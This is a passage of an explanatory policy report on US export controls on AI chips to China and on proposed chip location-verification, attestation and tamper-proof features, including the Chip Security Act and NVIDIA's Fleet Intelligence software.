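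The conditions leave almost no reason to design another chip for China alone. To qualify, a chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Shipments of it to China may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers, so the quota for a China-only chip would be zero. The exporter must also show that it isn't delaying American orders or diverting factory capacity from them, and an independent American laboratory must test samples of each shipment.

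The government also takes a share of the money. In August 2025, NVIDIA and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for licences, according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*. In December, President Trump announced a 25% fee for the H200, which took the legal form of an import duty, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The company pays the duty when the chips, which are made in Taiwan, enter the United States for required testing. On a chip valued at $20,000, the duty is $5,000, half the $10,000 profit per chip in the earlier invented example.

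Licences did not guarantee sales. The administration approved nearly 900,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. But China restricted imports to favour its own chipmakers, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). NVIDIA then said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips and gave no reason. Those chips had brought in $2.4 billion in the previous quarter, about 2% of its data-centre revenue.

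Two days later, on 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule on remote access, because Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they couldn't buy. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give companies based in China or certain other countries access to a combined TPP of more than 12 million. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

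The limit of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 758 H100s. Rubin does 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of at least 140,000, so 86 Rubin chips, barely more than one standard rack, would exceed the limit. Unless officials raise it, a data centre will be able to rent fewer chips to Chinese customers with each new generation.

The rule may not survive in its current form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously advised that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power. A court could find that Congress never gave the bureau this authority. NVIDIA supports a law that would grant it, according to Business Today's *Nvidia creates new security and compliance roles*.

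The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the bank Jefferies expected the remote-access rule to cut NVIDIA's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the following year. NVIDIA expected no loss because so many other customers were waiting for Vera Rubin. If NVIDIA is right, it has little reason to make a special chip for China until supply catches up with demand.

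### Regulation and co-design

Regulation works much faster than co-design. The 2023 rule took effect 23 days after publication, and the H20 requirement applied immediately. RIKEN, by contrast, began the basic design of FugakuNEXT in 2025 and doesn't expect to settle the GPU's arithmetic until mid-2027.

Export controls also apply to companies that want nothing from the government, whereas the Department of Energy could influence only the vendors that signed its contracts. American controls cover many chips made abroad because the factories use American technology. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security told factories to treat an order from a Chinese-owned company as suspect if the product would have more than 50 billion transistors and stacked memory.

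An export limit on performance can only make a chip worse. US officials could use one to stop NVIDIA from selling the H100 in China, but not to get more FP64 (double-precision) performance or better error correction for Sandia National Laboratories. Officials can encourage a feature, however, by offering to exempt chips that have it. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security invited proposals for chips that buyers could not combine into very large AI systems, which it might have exempted from the controls.

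Co-design and export controls also need opposite approaches to secrecy. Co-design works best when both sides share their plans years ahead, but buyers stockpile chips if regulators announce a limit early. The bureau gave this as a reason for refusing to delay its 2022 rule by six months. It acknowledged that acting quickly might have unintended effects and invited comments after publication. Vendors therefore design for limits that may change before they recover their costs. NVIDIA's H20 charge was almost ten times the public spending on all five Forward rounds.

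A vendor that obeys one government can offend another. According to Game Industry Library (2026), NVIDIA's annual report warns of possible penalties in China after antitrust regulators there objected to its compliance with American controls, which required weaker products for Chinese customers.

### Do the controls protect security or help rivals?

The security argument is that advanced AI models can improve weapons design, target recognition, missile guidance and military planning, so limiting China's access to chips limits these uses. Saif Khan, who worked on technology and security in the Biden White House, said the January 2026 rule could allow about two million chips like the H200 into China. The News International's *US formally approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China* quotes him as comparing this to the total computing power of a typical leading American AI company.

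There is good evidence that the controls slow Chinese AI companies. An analyst's estimate in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* puts rented foreign data centres at about 30% of these companies' AI computing power before the November rule. After the rule, Tencent said its next generation of models could take longer to develop, and Alibaba said it might build fewer data centres than planned.

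It is much harder to show that the controls delayed a weapon. Military users need far fewer chips than Tencent does, and some chips reach China despite the controls. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Supermicro over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. The controls also haven't kept China from building very large scientific computers. China's LineShine, the fastest in the world in 2026, is far above the 100 petaflops that worried officials in 2022.

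Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, argued for years that export controls hand the Chinese market to rivals such as Huawei, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación* (2026). An older case partly supports his argument. In 2015 the US government refused to let Intel supply processors for an upgrade of China's Tianhe-2 supercomputer. A Chinese defence university used its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, instead, and the upgraded machine appeared in the rankings in 2018. But the university presented its design only three months after the refusal, so it must have started work before the refusal.

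Huawei released its first large AI chip, the Ascend 910, in 2019, before the AI chip controls began, so the controls don't explain well why China designs such chips. They explain much better why its AI companies use them. Engineers who would have stayed with NVIDIA's software now have to get Huawei's software working, and the faults they report help Huawei improve its next chip.

Selling more American chips would not necessarily reverse this. By 2026 China was holding back H200s that Washington had approved, so Huang's argument was stronger in 2022, when Chinese companies could still buy freely and preferred NVIDIA. Chinese chips still lag, which gives the United States an advantage, but the value of the controls will fall as Huawei catches up.

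## Could governments get security and verification features built into AI chips?

Export controls apply when a chip crosses a border, but officials have few ways of knowing where it goes next, and even inspections can fail. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the defendants in the alleged Supermicro smuggling scheme showed inspectors non-working copies of servers, with serial-number stickers, after shipping the real ones to China.

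Some governments and researchers therefore want the chips to provide evidence too. A chip could show roughly where it is, or prove which firmware (built-in control software) it is running. It could also help countries check whether others are keeping an agreement to limit AI training.

### Location from signal delay

The usual method uses a "landmark", a trusted server at a known place. The landmark sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the landmark measures how long this took. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark.

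Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 10 milliseconds. The signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. The chip is probably within 1,000 km, because light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre than in a vacuum.

A chip that takes 40 milliseconds to reply could be up to 6,000 km away, far enough to be in Beijing, or it could be in the next building on a congested network. A slow reply therefore doesn't prove that a chip is in China, though a quick one can rule that out.

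Accuracy depends mainly on having a landmark nearby. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a prototype that used 167 landmarks to place an old NVIDIA V100 within 270 km of its declared site, and rejected all 11 decoys. It placed a newer B200, in an area with more landmarks, within 44 km. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the best possible accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An accuracy of 20 miles is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which building it is in.

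The landmark must also verify that the reply came from the right chip and not from another machine closer by. A secret key inside the chip can prove this. The prototype instead used small timing differences inside each die as a fingerprint, which gives a weaker guarantee but works on rented GPUs on which the customer can't use such a key.

A chip in a warehouse or on a ship can't reply to a delay check, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest using these checks as a first test, and sending inspectors or asking for live video when something looks wrong. They also propose asking owners at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips, which requires no special chip feature.

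Estimates of how long delay checks would take to develop vary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates them as highly feasible but allows two to four years. Avellar and Grunewald expect development to take about a year, at relatively low cost, because the checks can use security features that current chips already have.

### Attestation and confidential computing

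Remote attestation lets a chip prove to a distant computer what it is and which firmware it is running. In the version NVIDIA described in May 2026, software on the server requests measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, and the GPU signs them with a certificate that traces back to NVIDIA. An online service compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA created when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

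Passing the check shows that the GPU is genuine and that its firmware is unaltered and up to date, but not what the customer is using the GPU for.

NVIDIA offers attestation because commercial customers want confidential computing, which encrypts data and protects it even while the chip processes it. For example, a hospital might run an AI model on patient records in a rented data centre. The hospital first asks the GPU for attestation, and releases the key to the records only if the GPU passes. The cloud company owns the machine but can't read the records. An AI company can protect a valuable model in the same way.

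Confidential computing has value in other markets (a positive *S* in the earlier profit calculation), so vendors have reason to develop it without public money. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) attributes its development to demand for better security for models and data. When the paper was written, GPU versions couldn't yet protect work spread over several GPUs, but NVIDIA had suggested that its next generation would.

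Governments need stronger protection than most commercial customers do. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found that leading chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA already had many of the necessary features. But commercial security isn't usually designed to resist a well-funded attacker who has the chip in a laboratory, as a smuggler's customer might. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of technical work to close the gaps, mostly to make the hardware resist or reveal tampering.

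### Checking an agreement on AI training

Suppose several countries agree not to train any model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In a large training run, an H100 might average 40% of its top 16-bit speed, or about 396 trillion operations a second. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach the limit in about 290 days, and 100,000 in about 29. A company could also divide the run among several sites. An inspector who knows only how many chips each site has can't tell whether the chips were used to train one large model or a hundred small ones.

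Petrie and colleagues propose "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs, to solve this problem. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a simpler "guarantee processor", through which all its data and instructions would pass. The guarantee processors could add up the work done on a model across many chips and sign a statement that the total was below the limit, without revealing the exact number or anything about the model. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the signing keys and could also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

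The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run that exceeded the limit or blocking the chip if the owner hadn't installed a firmware update in the previous three months. Either the chip's owner alone or a group of states could set the rules. In its report, CNAS proposed a similar security module that would stop a chip working unless it had an up-to-date operating licence from the manufacturer or a regulator.

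*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses hardware that would limit how many accelerators can work together. The Bureau of Industry and Security had invited proposals on this idea in 2023. Such a limit would be simpler than counting every operation, but it would also restrict harmless large jobs.

According to Petrie and colleagues, verification could stop an agreement from collapsing by reducing what a country can gain from cheating. In their simple model, the agreement holds if cheating gives at most a 75% chance of winning the AI race, uncoordinated development has at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and winning is worth no more than about 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, and losing the race or causing a catastrophe is worth nothing, then cheating at these limits is worth roughly 0.9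 × 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.01, which is about the same as keeping the agreement. If faster detection cut the chance of winning to 50%, cheating would be worth only about 0.68. These values are very hard to estimate for a real government, so the model is more useful for explaining why detection matters than for predicting whether a treaty would last.

Even a perfect flexHEG couldn't detect a user's purpose. Looking for weaknesses in a computer system requires much the same calculations whether the user wants to repair or exploit them. A country that makes its own chips could also leave the agreement by producing chips without the feature.

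Governments may be able to check compliance with an agreement without redesigning the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests connecting devices that both sides have inspected to the cables between servers, where they would record random samples of the traffic. A government could attach these devices to machines already in use, so it wouldn't have to persuade NVIDIA to change its chips.

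### From China's questions to the Chip Security Act

In May 2025, eight members of the US House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to add location verification before export, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version. The act would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

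The Senate version would have required location verification within 180 days. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* reports that officials would also have had a year to study stronger measures, including tamper protection and checks on what a chip was computing, and could then have required them within another two years. The stronger measures would have been much more likely to change chip designs, because software alone can't protect a chip from someone who takes it apart.

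In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that officials explore location verification for AI chips with industry. At the end of that month, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over its H20 chip and demanded documents on an alleged back door (a hidden way into the chip) that could serve as a remote kill switch, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips*. NVIDIA denied that any back door existed.

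NVIDIA then published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which addressed American politicians as much as Chinese officials. It compared kill switches to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device the US government introduced in 1993. Officials could obtain stored copies of the chip's keys and read messages, but researchers found serious flaws, and customers lost confidence. NVIDIA argued that a kill switch would give attackers a single weak point and that the owner could never remove the switch. It did not object to optional software under the customer's control.

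In December 2025, NVIDIA confirmed that it had built location verification software. The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) reports that the program could use a GPU's confidential computing features and estimate its location from delays in communicating with NVIDIA's servers. Customers would choose whether to install it. NVIDIA said its servers could only read data from the program and could not control the chip, and it planned to publish the program's source code.

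The industry still opposed a legal requirement. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also reports that they never put this in writing, and that NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is plausible, since the company had already demonstrated its software.

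On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software, now called Fleet Intelligence. The software was then monitoring more than 100,000 GPUs, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). That is only about a sixth of the number of H200s waiting in Hong Kong that month. NVIDIA gave no start date and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, disclosed no penalties for customers who fail to comply.

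The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. In early December 2026 the Act was close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 in March, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. On 3 December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

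The bill had become much easier for chipmakers to accept. The March text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the department a year to act. It can choose between software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including "periodic on-site audits", but they must be feasible on the day the Act becomes law. If the final version keeps this wording, NVIDIA could probably comply by using Fleet Intelligence and inspections, without adding circuitry to its chips.

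Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that periodic inspections give smugglers time to prepare. The Supermicro case supports that concern. The text allows the Commerce Department to order surprise visits but doesn't require it to.

### How could a government get stronger features?

**Joint research** would suit tamper-proof enclosures and guarantee processors, because neither is ready for a commercial AI chip. The British government's research agency ARIA commissioned the flexHEG study. Petrie and colleagues recommend starting with seals and cameras for servers already in use, and with an open-source guarantee processor, perhaps based on existing security designs such as OpenTitan. CNAS suggests that outside laboratories could develop the enclosures while chipmakers do most of the other work.

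A small prototype could be useful before any vendor adopts the design. For example, two governments could use it to test an AI model together without revealing the model or the test questions to each other. But the DOE's Forward programmes showed that vendors may drop an idea after it has been researched if they see no market for it, and nobody has shown that many commercial customers want an enclosure that can resist a foreign intelligence agency.

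Governments could make security and verification features **a purchase condition**, which would give vendors a customer for them. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring tamper protection and attestation in chips for high-security government work, as long as this doesn't make the chips too hard to buy. Government orders are too small to pay for a costly feature on every chip. Petrie and colleagues also suggest adding these requirements to FedRAMP, the US government's security standard for cloud services. That could have a larger effect because a cloud company may prefer to use the same chips for its government and private customers.

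CNAS proposed rewarding chipmakers with market access instead of money. Under an "advance export market commitment", the government would promise easier export rules for chips with an agreed set of security features. This could be worth far more than any development contract. If NVIDIA's licensed sales to China earned its overall gross margin, they produced about $1.8 billion of gross profit in one quarter of 2026, several times the hypothetical development cost used earlier.

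By late 2026 such a promise had lost much of its value in China, where officials were holding back approved H200s. The defence bill that includes the Chip Security Act would also block exports of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, so NVIDIA could not sell them there even if it added security features. Chipmakers also have good reason to doubt any long-term promise, because the rules changed for the H800 and then the H20.

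The offer could still work in other countries. Richard Rudometkin, whose company sells NVIDIA servers in Malaysia, told Martin that the new export rules were a hurdle for honest customers. He said he would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval.

**A confidential security review** would let government specialists look for faults before the design freeze. CNAS recommends programmes in which experts attack the security features, and public prizes for anyone who finds a weakness. Confidentiality would help the vendor be frank, as NVIDIA apparently was with Foster. But officials can't settle a public argument with an unpublished assurance, and a foreign buyer has little reason to trust a chip just because American officials have examined it.

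**A legal mandate** applies even to vendors that gain nothing from a feature, and prevents rivals from saving money by leaving the feature out. It works best for features that already exist. If Congress required tamper-proof enclosures within a year, vendors couldn't redesign and test their chips in time, and might have to stop exporting. A law could instead set a later date and pay for the research in the meantime. The Senate's original two-stage bill came close to this, but its two-year deadline for stronger features would have been tight for a chip that takes two to three years to develop.

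### Trust, new weaknesses and surveillance

Foreign buyers may reject a chip that sends data to an American company. China's complaint about the H20 shows that this suspicion can arise easily, even when the vendor denies that the chip has such a feature. But China was also encouraging its companies to buy from Huawei, so removing every security feature might not have satisfied its officials.

Publishing the source code of NVIDIA's monitoring program helps only partly, because customers also have to trust the GPU's circuits and firmware. For an international agreement, Petrie and colleagues want every part of the flexHEG open to inspection, with experts from rival countries taking sample chips apart to check that they match the published design. That would demand a lot of companies that guard their roadmaps closely.

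Another objection is that any new feature gives attackers another target. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that mandatory location checks could weaken the American and allied systems that depend on the chips. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, which is campaigning for the bill, replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the clause it quotes says only that the Act does not *require* features that could hinder a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing (stopping the chip outside a permitted area).

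The risk depends on what the feature can do. A fault in a program that only reads a chip's status could leak information or give a false location. Compulsory operating licences are more dangerous, because a fault or a stolen key could disable working chips. If a flexHEG needed an update every three months, a government that controlled the updates could shut down all of another country's devices within three months by withholding updates. Requiring several states to approve the rules would make this harder, but a buyer might still depend on their continued cooperation. NVIDIA's argument against kill switches is therefore much stronger against licences than against location checks.

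Surveillance is a concern even when nobody can switch the chip off. Fleet Intelligence collects information about how many GPUs there are, how heavily customers use them and what faults occur. A cloud company might not want NVIDIA to have all this information, especially if NVIDIA also supplies its competitors, and it might not want American officials to see it during an audit. NVIDIA says the program collects only data about the machines. A location check could reveal much less if it reported only whether the chip is in a permitted country.

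CAIS Action Fund argues that location checks protect privacy and would let the United States export more chips, because officials would no longer have to choose between broad bans and widespread smuggling. Exports to countries such as Malaysia could increase if officials relax the rules for monitored chips. But officials could also add monitoring while keeping the existing rules, which would burden buyers without making chips easier to get.

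### The chips already in use

A feature that needs new circuits would take years to reach most data centres. If a vendor agreed to add it in early 2027 and needed three years to develop it, the first chips would arrive in 2030. The table shows the share of computing power in use that would then have the feature, assuming every new chip has it and each chip lasts five years.

| Years after launch | Sales of computing power stay constant | Sales double every year |
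|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 52% |
| 2 | 40% | 77% |
| 3 | 60% | 90% |

Fast growth would greatly speed up the change, but even in the right-hand column, a tenth of computing power would still lack the feature in 2033. An agreement that relied on the feature would also need a way to track the older chips. Smugglers would have a reason to prefer them, and owners might keep them running for longer than five years.

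Software can add some of these features to existing chips much sooner. Fleet Intelligence can monitor NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H20 and H200, but NVIDIA offers attestation through it only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The prototype that located a V100, a design from 2017, suggests that governments could also check the location of many older GPUs if their owners agree to run the software.
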